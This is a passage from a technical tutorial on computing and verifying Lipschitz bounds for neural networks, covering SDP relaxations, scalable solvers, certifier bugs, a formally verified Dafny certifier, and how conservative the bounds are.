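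It is also possible to split the matrix without changing the bound. In a plain chain of layers, the LipSDP matrix links each layer only to its neighbours, and all the other blocks are zero. Take f(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x)), with both multipliers and ρ equal to 1. The matrix is

```
      |  −1    1    0  |
M  =  |   1   −2    1  |
      |   0    1   −1  |
```

and its quadratic form is

−(Δx − Δz₁)² − (Δz₁ − Δz₂)².

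Each square involves only two adjacent layers, so we can replace the condition on the 3-by-3 matrix with two conditions on 2-by-2 matrices, dividing the −2 in the middle equally between them. A theorem on chordal sparsity (a pattern of zeros that includes this one) guarantees that such a split exists whenever M ≼ 0, so the smaller conditions are together equivalent to the original one. They are still coupled, because the solver has to choose how to divide the shared entries.

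Chordal methods help more with deep networks than with wide ones, because each piece must still include two whole adjacent layers. Wang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that these methods could not yet handle practical networks for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

### One layer at a time

Xu and Sivaranjani's ECLipsE method (2024) goes further and works through the layers in order. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* extends it to activation functions whose lowest slope is not zero, such as the leaky ReLU. For slopes between 0 and 1, divide the LipSDP matrix by −ρ and write Λ_k = 2T_k/ρ for the rescaled multipliers of layer k. The matrix must now have only positive eigenvalues. Eliminating one block after another, as in solving linear equations by hand, gives

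X₀ = I and X_k = Λ_k − ¼ Λ_k W_k X_{k−1}⁻¹ W_kᵀ Λ_k.

The large matrix has only positive eigenvalues exactly when every X_k does and so does X_{K−1} − W_KᵀW_K/ρ, where W_K is the last weight matrix. The matrix X_k contains everything that later layers need to know about the earlier ones. Once the multipliers are fixed, the best bound they allow is

L = √(largest eigenvalue of W_K X_{K−1}⁻¹ W_Kᵀ).

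So far this is exact. The relaxation comes in choosing the multipliers, because the best Λ₁ can depend on every later layer. At layer k, ECLipsE treats layer k + 1 as the last and finds the best Λ_k with a small SDP that involves two weight matrices. It then fixes Λ_k and moves to the next layer. The result is always a valid bound, although it may be looser than the one from LipSDP. With a single hidden layer, the next layer is the last, so the two methods agree, and ECLipsE certifies 1 for the ramp.

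The amount of computation grows linearly with depth, and *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* reports speed-ups of several orders of magnitude over conventional SDP methods. Wide layers still require a lot of computation because each small SDP grows with the width.

A closed-form variant needs no SDP at all. It uses one multiplier per layer, Λ_k = λ_k I, with

λ_k = 2/s_k, where s_k is the largest eigenvalue of W_k X_{k−1}⁻¹ W_kᵀ.

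Substituting this into the recursion shows that all eigenvalues of X_k lie between 1/s_k and 2/s_k. The lower limit implies that the final bound is never worse than the product bound, and the upper limit implies that it can be better by at most a factor of √2 per hidden layer. For the ramp, the bound improves by the full factor, from 2 to √2.

This formula isn't always optimal when each layer has one multiplier, although *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* presents it that way. On the ramp, the small SDP with a single multiplier can get as close to 1 as we like. The formula makes the smallest eigenvalue of X_k as large as possible, which is the best choice only if the next layer amplifies the corresponding direction most. The formula is still a valid choice and is very fast to compute.

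### Replacing the constraint with a penalty

Wang and colleagues kept the whole matrix but replaced the solver. Their program, LipDiff, moves the matrix inequality into the quantity to minimise:

ζ + c · max(0, λ_max(C)).

Here ζ is twice the Lipschitz bound for a single class score, C is the LipSDP matrix rearranged with one extra row, and λ_max(C) is its largest eigenvalue. The second term penalizes violations of C ≼ 0. If c is too small, the minimizer may violate this inequality, and the minimum would then not be a valid bound.

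They find a suitable c by adding constraints that do not change the answer. If the input changes by at most 1, the output of hidden unit j can change by at most ‖w_j‖, where w_j is its row of weights. For one hidden layer, this gives

c = 2 + ‖w₁‖² + ‖w₂‖² + … + ‖w_n‖².

Wang and colleagues prove that, with this value, the penalised problem has the same optimum as LipSDP. They give a similar formula for deeper networks.

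The proof also shows how to get a valid bound from an unfinished calculation. If the largest eigenvalue of C is α > 0, raising ζ by cα and adjusting some of the other unknowns lowers every eigenvalue by α, which restores the inequality. The penalised objective already includes this increase, so half the objective's value is a valid bound at every step.

Suppose the calculation for the ramp stops at ζ = 1.8. This would imply a Lipschitz constant of 0.9, which is false. With the other unknowns at their optimal values, the largest eigenvalue is about 0.136, and c is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. The objective is then 1.8 + 4 · 0.136 ≈ 2.34, which gives a valid bound of 1.17.

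LipDiff minimises the objective by gradient descent, as in neural network training, and each step takes far less computation than an interior-point step. Most of that computation goes into estimating the largest eigenvalue with the Lanczos algorithm, which only multiplies the matrix by vectors and so can skip the zero blocks. On a CIFAR-10 network, skipping them cut the running time from about 7 hours to 46 minutes. However, LipDiff converges slowly. The number of steps needed to reach an error of ε grows like 1/ε², so reducing the error tenfold can take a hundred times as many steps.

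The final bound depends heavily on the starting point. Wang and colleagues started from multipliers they had derived to reproduce the product bound exactly, so the result can only improve on it. From a random start, the bound for the same CIFAR-10 network was still 1,732 after all 2,000 steps, compared with 14.8 from their start.

These are their results, with the best LipDiff variant for each network:

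| Network | Matrix rows | Product bound | Interior-point solver | LipDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, one hidden layer | 1,041 | 9.31 | 4.82 (55 s) | 4.86 (19 s) |
| Digits, two hidden layers of 512 | 1,809 | 17.29 | 7.43 (649 s) | 7.51 (129 s) |
| Digits, convolutional | 4,021 | 24.79 | out of memory | 13.08 (559 s) |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 22,529 | 35.45 | out of memory | 14.82 (46 min) |
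| AlexNet, final three layers | 17,409 | 67.77 | not reported | 22.41 |
| AlexNet, three convolutional layers | 140,609 | 2,886.73 | not reported | 2,354.77 |

The times are only roughly comparable, since LipDiff ran on graphics processors and MOSEK did not. Every row except the last gives a bound for a single class score, and a bound for the whole vector of scores could be larger. The improvement on the CIFAR-10 network makes certified radii about 2.4 times larger, which is worth 46 minutes of calculation for a network that someone will use many times. LipDiff's memory use grows roughly with the number of matrix entries, from 118 MB for the smallest network to 60 GB for the CIFAR-10 network.

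For AlexNet, Wang and colleagues combined the penalty method with splitting. The product of the bounds for the two parts is about 53,000, down 73% from about 196,000. The 53,000 figure is not a bound for the whole of AlexNet because it leaves out the first two convolutional layers. Including them would multiply both figures by the same factor, so the relative reduction would stay the same.

*A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* lists a LipDiff run of about 8 hours on ImageNet. It labels the network ResNet18, but the product bound it gives, 195,633, is that of the two AlexNet parts, so the entry is not evidence that LipDiff has certified a ResNet18.

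### Convolutions and residual connections

A convolutional layer has few weights but reuses them at every position in the image. Writing it as an ordinary weight matrix repeats those weights thousands of times, so three layers of AlexNet led to a matrix with 140,609 rows. Storing that matrix in full at double precision would take about 158 GB.

Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer (2024), in *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools*, avoid writing out the repeated weights. They treat a convolution as a system that moves across its input and remembers the values it has just passed, like the recurrent networks of the previous section. A one-dimensional example is

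y(i) = u(i) + u(i−1).

Let the state x(i) hold the previous input, so x(i+1) = u(i) and y(i) = u(i) + x(i). With the storage function V = 2(Δx)², the dissipation inequality for a gain of 2 becomes

2(Δu)² − 2(Δx)² ≤ 4(Δu)² − (Δu + Δx)²,

which rearranges to (Δu − Δx)² ≥ 0. A 2-by-2 matrix inequality therefore proves a Lipschitz constant of at most 2 for signals of any length. The ordinary weight matrix for a signal of 1,000 samples would have 1,000 rows.

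A bound that covers every signal length can be slightly loose. The true constant of this convolution is about 1.62 for a signal of two samples, but for 1,000 samples it is so close to 2 that the difference doesn't matter.

For images, the system has two states, one passing information along the rows and the other along the columns. A quadratic storage function with a separate part for each direction still gives a valid bound, though in two dimensions not always the smallest possible one. Pauli and colleagues work through the network recursively, with a condition for each layer. Their method also covers fully connected layers, GroupSort activations, pooling and strided convolutions, which skip positions. They tested it on several architectures trained on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, and report that it scales better than earlier SDP methods.

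Max pooling replaces each small window of an image with its largest value. If the windows don't overlap, this never increases the l2 distance between two inputs. AlexNet's windows overlap, so one changed pixel can affect several outputs. With 3-by-3 windows placed two pixels apart, a pixel can appear in four windows, so pooling can increase the distance by a factor of up to √4 = 2. A full bound for AlexNet must include this factor for each pooling layer.

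The matrix inequality extends easily to residual connections. A residual block computes y = x + Gφ(Wx + b), so its output changes by Δy = Δx + GΔz. This change is linear in Δx and Δz, which the inequality already uses, so we only need to replace ‖W₂Δz‖² in the one-layer inequality with ‖Δx + GΔz‖².

The benefit can be large when the two paths partly cancel. The block y = x − ReLU(x) returns x for negative inputs and zero for positive ones, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Adding the constants of the two paths gives 2. In the matrix inequality with ρ = 1 and a multiplier of 1, the left-hand side is

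(Δx − Δz)² − (Δx)² + 2Δz(Δx − Δz) = −(Δz)²,

which is never positive, so it certifies the true constant. Skip connections that span several layers do add blocks to the matrix away from its diagonal, which spoils the simple pattern of neighbours. Pauli and colleagues' layer-by-layer approach can still handle networks with residual layers.

### Attention and transformers

Standard dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, so no Lipschitz bound can be computed for it. An attention layer receives a sequence of tokens, vectors representing, for example, pieces of text. Each output is a weighted average of the linearly transformed tokens, with weights that depend on products of the tokens with one another.

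Consider tokens with a single number each, and set all the layer's weight matrices to 1. The output for the first token is

(Σ_j e^(x₁x_j) x_j) / (Σ_j e^(x₁x_j)).

Let the three tokens be 0, a and −a. The output for the first is 0, because the three averaging weights are equal and the values cancel. Now change the first token from 0 to a small number δ. The layer gives more weight to a and less to −a, and the output becomes approximately

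δ(1 + 2a²)/3.

At a = 10 the slope is 67, and at a = 100 it is about 6,667. Since a can be as large as we like, no constant bounds the slope for all inputs. Better solvers cannot change this. A finite bound requires either limiting the inputs or using a different layer.

Brau and colleagues describe several replacements for dot-product attention in their October 2026 tutorial. One uses the negative squared distance between transformed tokens instead of their product. This makes the layer Lipschitz, but the bound gets worse as the sequence gets longer. Another rescales the attention scores during training.

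LipsFormer changes the rest of the transformer too. It computes attention scores with a scaled cosine similarity, adds weights to the residual connections, and replaces layer normalisation, which divides each token by the spread of its entries and so amplifies small changes without limit as that spread approaches zero. Brau and colleagues consider these designs more useful for stable training than for certification. A Lipschitz certificate is therefore not currently practical for a standard language model.

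### Solver errors and the final matrix

All these methods give a valid bound in theory, but a computer rounds numbers and stops after finitely many steps, so the computed Lipschitz bound may be too small. Every radius certified with that bound would then be too large.

A general-purpose SDP solver stops when the constraints hold approximately. On the digit network with two hidden layers of 512, Wang and colleagues got 7.43 from MOSEK and 7.38 from SCS, a solver whose steps need less computation. They could not tell whether the lower number was a valid bound. When they limited SCS to about 50 iterations, it could return zero or infinity.

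The remedy is the eigenvalue check described earlier for LipSDP, which does not rely on the solver's report of success. At the exact optimum the largest eigenvalue is usually zero, and rounding can make the computed value slightly positive or slightly negative, so it is safer to leave a small margin below zero. For the ramp, changing the multipliers from 1 to 1.001 and ρ from 1 to 1.002 lowers the largest eigenvalue to about −0.0007, which is much larger in magnitude than ordinary rounding errors, and raises the certified constant only from 1 to 1.001.

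A rigorous check also needs a bound on the error in the eigenvalue calculation. The stored weights and the multipliers returned by the solver are exact fractions, so a program can eliminate the blocks of −M one by one in exact arithmetic and confirm that every pivot is positive. This takes too long for large matrices. A faster method subtracts a small multiple of the identity from −M and attempts a Cholesky factorisation, which works only for matrices with positive eigenvalues. If the factorisation succeeds and the amount subtracted exceeds a proven limit on its rounding error, −M has only positive eigenvalues.

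LipDiff's repair step also depends on an accurate eigenvalue. The Lanczos algorithm approaches the largest eigenvalue from below, so its estimate can be too low. In the ramp example, an estimate of 0.03 instead of 0.136 would have given a false bound of 0.96. For the digit and CIFAR-10 networks, Wang and colleagues used Lanczos to speed up the search but computed the reported values from exact eigenvalues (up to floating-point error). The matrix for AlexNet's convolutional layers was too large for an exact computation, so they relied on the Lanczos estimate. Their figure of 2,354.77 and the combined figure of 53,000 are therefore estimates of upper bounds.

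### Singular values from below and from above

The product bound has the same problem, even though it needs no SDP. Programs often estimate the largest singular value ‖W‖ of a weight matrix W by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector v by WᵀW and rescales it to length 1. The estimate, ‖Wv‖, is never larger than ‖W‖ but can be smaller.

Suppose W has singular values 2 and 1.9, and v starts with equal parts in the two corresponding directions. After five iterations, the estimate of the largest singular value is 1.974, or 1.3% too low. If 20 layers all had this error, their product would be about 23% too low and every certified radius about 30% too large. More iterations reduce the error, but the size of the remaining error is usually unknown.

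Brau and colleagues recommend Gram iteration, which approaches the largest singular value from above. It starts with G₁ = WᵀW and squares the matrix at each step, G_{t+1} = G_t². The largest singular value of G_t is ‖W‖ raised to the power 2ᵗ. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, is never smaller than the largest singular value, so

‖W‖ ≤ ‖G_t‖_F^(1/2ᵗ).

For the example above, G₁ gives 2.32 and G₅ gives 2.001. Stopping early makes the certificate weaker but still valid. Each round takes more computation than a round of power iteration, because it multiplies two matrices instead of a matrix and a vector. The extra computation is acceptable when the bound needs computing only once, after training. Rounding errors remain, so a strict guarantee also needs exact arithmetic or a safety margin.

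*A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* has a more serious version of the problem. To save time, its method tests each layer's norm only on a random subspace with m dimensions, far fewer than the layer's n inputs. This can miss the direction that the layer stretches most. For a layer with a single output, if m is one hundredth of n, a random subspace typically captures only about a tenth of the norm, so the computed bound is about ten times too small. For general weight matrices, this example contradicts the paper's claim that its bounds hold with high probability.

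### A formally verified certifier

Ordinary programming errors can do even more damage. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) examined the certification program that Leino and co-authors had published for their "globally robust" networks. The program computes the Lipschitz bounds in advance, then certifies each prediction from its scores. Tobler and colleagues found three ways to make it certify predictions that were not robust.

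In the most dramatic case, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary digit classifier with 98.45% accuracy and no special protection. They then repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer and doubled those in the last, which has no meaningful effect on the network's true Lipschitz constant. A bug involving small weights made the program compute far smaller constants than before, and it reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test images were both correctly classified and robust at an l2 radius of 1.58. They found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the images it had certified.

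Someone could use this bug to publish a fragile model that appears to have an excellent certificate, though an adversarial attack would expose the fraud. Rescaling the layers in this way is also a useful test for other certifiers, because it should leave the certified radii unchanged.

Another bug, in the comparison of scores, made the program certify a prediction at any radius if all the scores were equal, even though the margin is then zero and the smallest change could alter the class. An attacker who knows the weights can use gradient descent to search for an input whose scores are all zero. Tobler and colleagues found such inputs for models trained on handwritten digits, clothing images and CIFAR-10.

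The remaining flaw came from floating-point arithmetic. When the weights were tiny, the program computed a Lipschitz constant of exactly zero, which would mean that no change to the input could affect the output. All three flaws were in the program rather than in the certified radius formula, so checking the theorem would not have revealed them.

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a verifier that checks mathematical proofs about the code itself. Their certifier handles fully connected ReLU networks. For each pair of classes i and j, it computes a bound on how fast the difference between their scores can change:

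L_ij = ‖W₁‖ · … · ‖W_{K−1}‖ · ‖row j of W_K − row i of W_K‖.

It certifies a prediction j at radius ε only if the score of j exceeds that of every other class i by more than εL_ij. This test is the sharper version of the margin formula that Tsuzuku and colleagues proposed in 2018, with the product bound used for all layers before the last. The verified program's bounds are therefore looser than the SDP bounds, but their calculation is simple enough to verify completely.

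The program replaces floating-point numbers with arbitrary-precision fractions, and power iteration with an algorithm that bounds each matrix norm from above. This takes longer, but the program computes the norms only once per network. After that, each prediction needs only a few multiplications and comparisons.

The Dafny proof assumes that the network computes its scores with exact real numbers. In practice, networks use floating-point arithmetic, so their scores can differ slightly from those in the proof. Tobler and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover some of these floating-point problems.

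## How loose the certified gain is

A certified upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant can be valid and still be far larger than the constant itself. This excess is the bound's conservatism, and the usual way to express it is as a ratio:

conservatism = certified bound / true Lipschitz constant.

For the ramp network, the ratio is 2 with the product bound and 1 with LipSDP. The certified radius is the margin divided by both the bound and √2, so with a ratio of 10, every certified radius is a tenth of what the true constant would give.

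Measuring how loose a certified bound is means dividing it by the true Lipschitz constant, which is NP-hard to compute exactly. *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness* (Wang, Prakriya and Jha, 2022) cites a stronger result by Matt Jordan and Alexandros Dimakis that, for ReLU networks with perturbations in the l∞ norm, even approximating the constant to within a fixed factor is NP-hard. For all but the smallest networks, researchers therefore have to compare a certified bound with something other than the true constant.

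### Substitutes for the true constant

A ReLU network is linear wherever the same units stay active. In principle, we can find its exact Lipschitz constant by listing every pattern of active and inactive units, using linear inequalities to rule out patterns that no input produces, and taking the largest gradient norm among the rest. With 16 hidden units there are 65,536 patterns, and a simpler search that skips the check took Wang and colleagues 4.8 seconds. With 64 units, the same search at the same speed would take about 43 million years. Exact solvers based on branch and bound can discard many patterns at once, but their worst-case running time is still exponential.

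For larger networks, the most informative substitute for the exact gain is a lower bound, either the largest gradient norm at many sampled inputs or the largest ratio of output change to input change over many pairs of inputs. If the certified bound is U and the best lower bound is B, the conservatism is between 1 and U/B. When U/B is large, we can't tell whether the certificate is loose or the sampling missed the steepest part of the function.

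Many papers compare their bounds with the product bound instead. This measures the improvement over an older method but not the remaining excess, which can still be a factor of a thousand even when the new bound is a thousand times smaller than the product bound.

CLEVER, a method that Tsui-Wei Weng and co-authors proposed in 2018, estimates the constant itself. It samples gradients around an image in batches, records the largest norm in each batch, and fits an extreme-value distribution to these maxima. The estimate is the upper end of the fitted distribution. It can be too high or too low, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

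An estimate extrapolated from sampled gradients can be too low. The step function from the first section has a slope of 10 between 9.9 and 10 and zero everywhere else. Between x = 4 and x = 10, the slope is nonzero on one sixtieth of the interval, so there is about a 43% chance that fifty random samples all have zero gradient, which makes the estimate zero. More samples would solve the problem here, but in an image with thousands of pixels the steep region can be a far smaller share of the space.

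### The formal constant

Because LipSDP uses only the slope limits of the activation functions, its bound has to cover every combination of slopes, including combinations that no input produces. The largest gradient norm over all these combinations is the formal Lipschitz constant. For a network with one hidden layer and a single output, it is

max over s₁, …, s_n in [0, 1] of ‖W₁ᵀ diag(s₁, …, s_n) W₂ᵀ‖₂.

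A norm is convex, so the maximum occurs with every slope at 0 or 1. The formal constant is never smaller than the true one, and LipSDP's bound is never smaller than the formal constant. The conservatism of LipSDP is therefore the product of two ratios:

(LipSDP bound / formal constant) × (formal constant / true constant).

The two ratios have different causes, and reducing them takes different methods.

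The first ratio exceeds 1 in a small example with two inputs. Take three unit vectors a₁, a₂ and a₃ in the plane, 120 degrees apart, and let

f(x) = ReLU(a₁·x) + ReLU(a₂·x) + ReLU(a₃·x).

The gradient is the sum of the vectors whose units are active. Each vector has length 1, any two add up to minus the third, and all three add up to zero. The gradient's length is therefore at most 1, and the formal and true constants are both 1. The product bound is √1.5 · √3 ≈ 2.121, and the LipSDP bound is 1.061.

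To see where the extra 6% comes from, write each slope as (1 + s_i)/2, where s_i is 1 for an active unit and −1 for an inactive one. Because the three vectors add up to zero and a_i·a_j = −½ for each pair, the squared gradient norm is

¼(3 − s₁s₂ − s₁s₃ − s₂s₃).

This is largest when the signs differ as much as possible. At least two of any three signs must be equal, so the three products add up to at least −1 and the maximum is 1. A semidefinite program cannot work with signs directly, so it replaces each sign with a unit vector and each product with an inner product. Three unit vectors can point 120 degrees apart, which makes each inner product −½ and their sum −1.5. The maximum then rises to 4.5/4 = 1.125, whose square root is 1.061.

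This program maximises, whereas LipSDP minimises ρ over the multipliers. Wang and colleagues prove that the two are duals with the same optimum when the network has one hidden layer and one output. In their tests on a network with 256 hidden units, both returned 18.590, but the maximisation took 4.1 seconds and LipSDP took 758. However, if a solver stops the maximisation early, its value can be below the formal constant, while any multipliers that satisfy the LipSDP inequality give a valid bound. A certificate therefore still needs the multipliers, which many solvers return along with the maximum.

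### How much the relaxation can lose

For one hidden layer and a single output, there is a limit to how much replacing signs with vectors can inflate the answer. Wang and colleagues obtain it from a 1998 result by Yurii Nesterov, which uses random rounding. Take the optimal unit vectors, draw a random direction, and turn each vector into a sign according to which side of the perpendicular plane it falls on. For a squared norm like the one above, the resulting signs achieve on average at least 2/π of the program's optimum. Some choice of signs must do at least as well as the average, so the optimum is at most π/2 times the true maximum over signs. Taking square roots gives

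LipSDP bound ≤ √(π/2) · formal constant ≈ 1.253 · formal constant.

In the 120-degree example, every random plane leaves two vectors on one side and one on the other, so rounding recovers the exact answer of 1.

A better general guarantee is probably not achievable. Wang and colleagues cite a proof that approximating the closely related matrix-norm problem within a factor smaller than √(π/2) is NP-hard. That is a worst-case result, so other methods can still do better on particular networks.

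For l∞ perturbations, the gradient is measured by the sum of its absolute values. Writing that sum as a maximum requires another sign variable for each input, and the quantity to maximise is no longer a squared norm. The semidefinite program's bound is then within a factor of Grothendieck's constant of the formal constant. The exact value of Grothendieck's constant is unknown, but it is less than 1.783. For lp perturbations with p strictly between 1 and 2, the hardness results that Wang and colleagues cite make it unlikely that the bound can be kept within a fixed factor.

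They also measured the bounds on networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. The lower bound in each case is the largest gradient norm at 200,000 random inputs, for the score of a single class:

| Norm and hidden layers | Sampled lower bound | SDP bound | Product bound | SDP / sampled | Product / sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l2, 8 units | 6.527 | 6.531 | 11.035 | 1.00 | 1.69 |
| l2, 64 units | 11.901 | 12.573 | 22.501 | 1.06 | 1.89 |
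| l2, 256 units | 14.610 | 18.590 | 35.716 | 1.27 | 2.44 |
| l∞, 8 units | 134.76 | 142.19 | 411.90 | 1.06 | 3.06 |
| l∞, 256 units | 306.98 | 425.04 | 2,697.38 | 1.38 | 8.79 |
| l∞, 2 layers of 64 | 311.88 | 529.42 | 9,023.65 | 1.70 | 28.9 |
| l∞, 7 layers of 64 | 1,130.6 | 8,327.2 | 82,370,000 | 7.37 | about 73,000 |

In the l2 norm, the bound for 8 units is almost exact. For 256 units, the bound is 1.27 times the sampled value. This ratio can exceed the guaranteed 1.253 because the guarantee compares the bound with the formal constant. The guarantee implies that the formal constant is at least 18.590/1.2533 ≈ 14.83, which is more than the 14.610 found by sampling.

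For these single-layer networks, the formal and true constants are almost certainly equal. There are 784 inputs and at most 256 hidden units, so unless the rows of the first weight matrix are linearly dependent, every combination of values at the hidden units has an input that produces it. Every activation pattern therefore occurs for some input, whatever the biases are. The true constant of the 256-unit network is therefore between 14.83 and 18.59, and none of the 200,000 samples landed in the steepest region. The relaxation accounts for at most a factor of 1.253 of the excess, and sampling error accounts for the rest.

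No such guarantee is known for deeper networks, and Wang and colleagues leave the question open. With seven hidden layers, the certified bound could be exact or up to 7.4 times too large. It is still roughly 10,000 times lower than the product bound. The gap between certified and sampled values also grew with depth in the MaxMin networks described earlier.

### The complete set of ReLU constraints

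Adding more constraints can tighten the relaxation. *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* splits the inputs into cases by sign to find every valid constraint. Any vector v equals D|v|, where |v| holds the absolute values of its entries and D is a diagonal matrix of their signs. The ReLU's output is then ½(I + D)|v|. For two inputs with sign matrices D₁ and D₂, the input change Δv and the output change Δz are both linear in the absolute values of the two inputs.

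A quadratic constraint is valid if, for every pair D₁ and D₂, the matrix of the resulting quadratic form is copositive, meaning that the form is never negative on vectors with no negative entries. D₁ and D₂ can each take 2ⁿ values, which gives the 4ⁿ conditions mentioned earlier. Testing even one of these conditions exactly is hard, so the paper uses a sufficient condition, which requires the matrix to be the sum of one with no negative eigenvalues and one with no negative entries.

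In the earlier example with three ReLUs, lowering the bound from 1.2528 to 1.1817 raised the computing time from 0.3 to 3.6 seconds. A simpler additional constraint from the same paper,

(Δv₁ − Δv₂)² + 2Δz₁Δz₂ ≥ 0,

left the bound at 1.2528.

We can confirm by hand that the lower value is exact. The network has three inputs, two units in its first hidden layer and one in its second. The two rows of the first weight matrix are linearly independent, so some input makes all three units active, whatever the biases are. The gradient there has norm 1.1817, and the true constant can't be smaller than that, so the complete set leaves no conservatism in this example.

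In general, these constraints cannot bring the bound below the formal constant. ReLU inputs can produce any combination of slopes between 0 and 1, so an incremental constraint valid for all ReLU inputs has to allow every combination. With an exact test for copositivity, the bound could get as close to the formal constant as we like, but the test would be as hard as computing the formal constant.

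### Activation patterns that no input produces

The second source of conservatism is the gap between the formal constant and the true one. A network with two hidden units can compute the identity:

x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

Its true Lipschitz constant is 1. The formal constant is 2 because it is computed as if both slopes could be 1 at the same time, which would make the gradient 1 + 1 = 2. No input makes both units active, since x and −x cannot both be positive. LipSDP and the product bound also give 2.

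Better incremental constraints don't help with this. Change only the biases to get

ReLU(x + 2) − ReLU(2 − x).

For x between −2 and 2, both units are active and the function equals 2x, so its true Lipschitz constant is 2. This network has the same weights as the previous one, and biases cancel in incremental constraints, so any bound derived from those constraints must hold for both networks. The smallest such bound is 2.

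The example also shows a mistake in a common sanity check. Some papers multiply all the weight matrices together and treat the norm of the product as a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. For the identity network the product is 1·1 + (−1)·(−1) = 2, twice the true constant, so a valid certificate of 1 would fail the check. The product is the gradient when every unit is active. Its norm is always a lower bound on the formal constant, but it is a lower bound on the true constant only if some input activates every unit.

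The second ratio has no upper limit. For example, the ramp network without its bias is zero everywhere, but its formal constant is 1. The √(π/2) guarantee does not limit this ratio, because it only limits the distance to the formal constant. Such gaps are likely to be common in deep networks, because units in a later layer receive only the non-negative outputs of the layer before. Even when the first layer can produce every pattern, later layers may not be able to.

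### Polynomial optimisation

Excluding impossible patterns requires a link between each slope and the value that determines it. Chen, Magron and colleagues (2020), in *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks*, write this link with polynomials. If a unit receives v, its output z satisfies

z(z − v) = 0, z ≥ v and z ≥ 0,

and its slope s satisfies

s(s − 1) = 0 and (s − ½)v ≥ 0.

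The second line allows only s = 1 for positive v and only s = 0 for negative v. Biases enter through v, so the method can distinguish networks that LipSDP treats alike. The Lipschitz bound is then the maximum of a polynomial subject to polynomial constraints.

Take the identity network with its units shifted slightly apart,

f(x) = ReLU(x − 0.1) − ReLU(−x − 0.1).

LipSDP still gives 2. The polynomial version has a maximum of 1, the true constant, because two slopes of 1 would require both x ≥ 0.1 and x ≤ −0.1. But for the unshifted network, the polynomial version also has a maximum of 2, because both units receive zero at x = 0 and the constraints then allow each slope to be either 0 or 1. The formulation is exact except at inputs where several units switch at once.

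Finding the maximum of a polynomial is hard in general, so Chen and colleagues use Jean-Bernard Lasserre's hierarchy of semidefinite programs. LipSDP proves its bound by adding constraints multiplied by non-negative numbers. The hierarchy also allows multipliers that are sums of squares of polynomials, and each higher level permits polynomials of higher degree. If the inputs lie in a bounded region, the bounds approach the exact maximum as the level rises.

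The size of these programs also rises quickly. For a network with 784 inputs and one hidden layer, the second level needs a matrix with 309,291 rows for each hidden unit, even after taking advantage of zeros in the problem. Chen and colleagues therefore use a cheaper version, designed for problems in which only a few linear constraints link all the variables. They compared it with LiPopt, a linear-programming hierarchy by Fabian Latorre and co-authors that bounds the formal constant. These are some of their results for single random networks in the l∞ norm, with the solving times in brackets:

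| Network | Sampled lower bound | Chen and colleagues | LiPopt, degree 3 | LiPopt, degree 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 inputs, 80 units, densest weights | 1.86 | 2.68 (10 s) | 4.68 (71 s) | out of memory |
| 40 inputs, layers of 40 and 10, sparser weights | 0.48 | 1.16 (166 s) | 1.68 (5 s) | 0.85 (7.8 h) |
| 40 inputs, layers of 40 and 10, densest weights | 0.62 | 2.05 (174 s) | 3.57 (6 s) | out of memory |

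For the first network, the new method reduces the largest possible conservatism from 2.5 to 1.4. This improvement probably comes from a tighter relaxation, not from the exact description of the slopes. A random 80-by-80 weight matrix is almost always invertible, so every activation pattern occurs and the formal and true constants are equal. On the second network, LiPopt at degree 4 gave a smaller bound than the new method even though it treats the slopes as independent, but it took 7.8 hours, while the new method took under three minutes. These results show that polynomial methods can tighten bounds for small networks, but they don't isolate the benefit of excluding impossible patterns.

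LiPopt is also impractical for all but small networks. Wang and colleagues estimated that running it at degree 3 would take at least 200 hours for a digit-recognition network with only 8 hidden units. At degree 2, LiPopt gave an l∞ bound of 1,011.65 for their 256-unit network, compared with 425.04 from their own program.

### Local bounds

Even the exact global constant can give a certified radius that is much too small, as it did for the ramp at x = 3. A local bound reduces this underestimate by covering only a region around the input.

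For a ball of radius δ around an input x_c, *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* works through the layers in order:

1. Evaluate the network at x_c to get the value v_c that each unit in the layer receives.
2. For each unit, compute a bound ℓ on how fast this value can change with the network's input. The matrix passed on from the earlier layers already contains the information needed.
3. Conclude that throughout the ball the value stays between v_c − δℓ and v_c + δℓ.
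4. Find the smallest and largest slopes of the activation function over this range, and use them in place of the global limits.
5. Choose the layer's multipliers with these limits and move on to the next layer.

For the identity network, neither unit switches between x = 1 and x = 3, so the local bound there is 1. Between −1 and 1 both units can switch, and the local bound is still 2. Splitting this region at zero gives a bound of 1 on each half. The network's slope is then at most 1 along a straight path between any two inputs in the region, so 1 is a valid bound for the whole region. Branch-and-bound methods use such splits, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

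Step 4 needs care with smooth activation functions. For tanh, the paper takes the largest slope from the end of the range nearest to zero. This is wrong when the range includes zero, where the slope peaks at 1. For a range from −1 to 2, the printed formula gives an upper limit of 0.42, and a bound that uses it may be too low. The paper's general rule, to take the smallest and largest slopes over the whole range, is correct.

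*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* compares its bounds with LipSDP's on random networks with 30 to 70 layers. Its most accurate variant computed local bounds for a ball of radius 1. Its bound was more than 10⁷ times smaller than LipSDP's for one network with 40 layers of 100 units, and more than 10⁹ times smaller for one with 60 layers of 120 units. These ratios do not measure how conservative LipSDP is, because its bounds were global, and the networks' true global constants may be many orders of magnitude larger than their local ones. The LipSDP bounds were also products of separate bounds for ten-layer pieces, because solving the full program would have exceeded the one-hour time limit.

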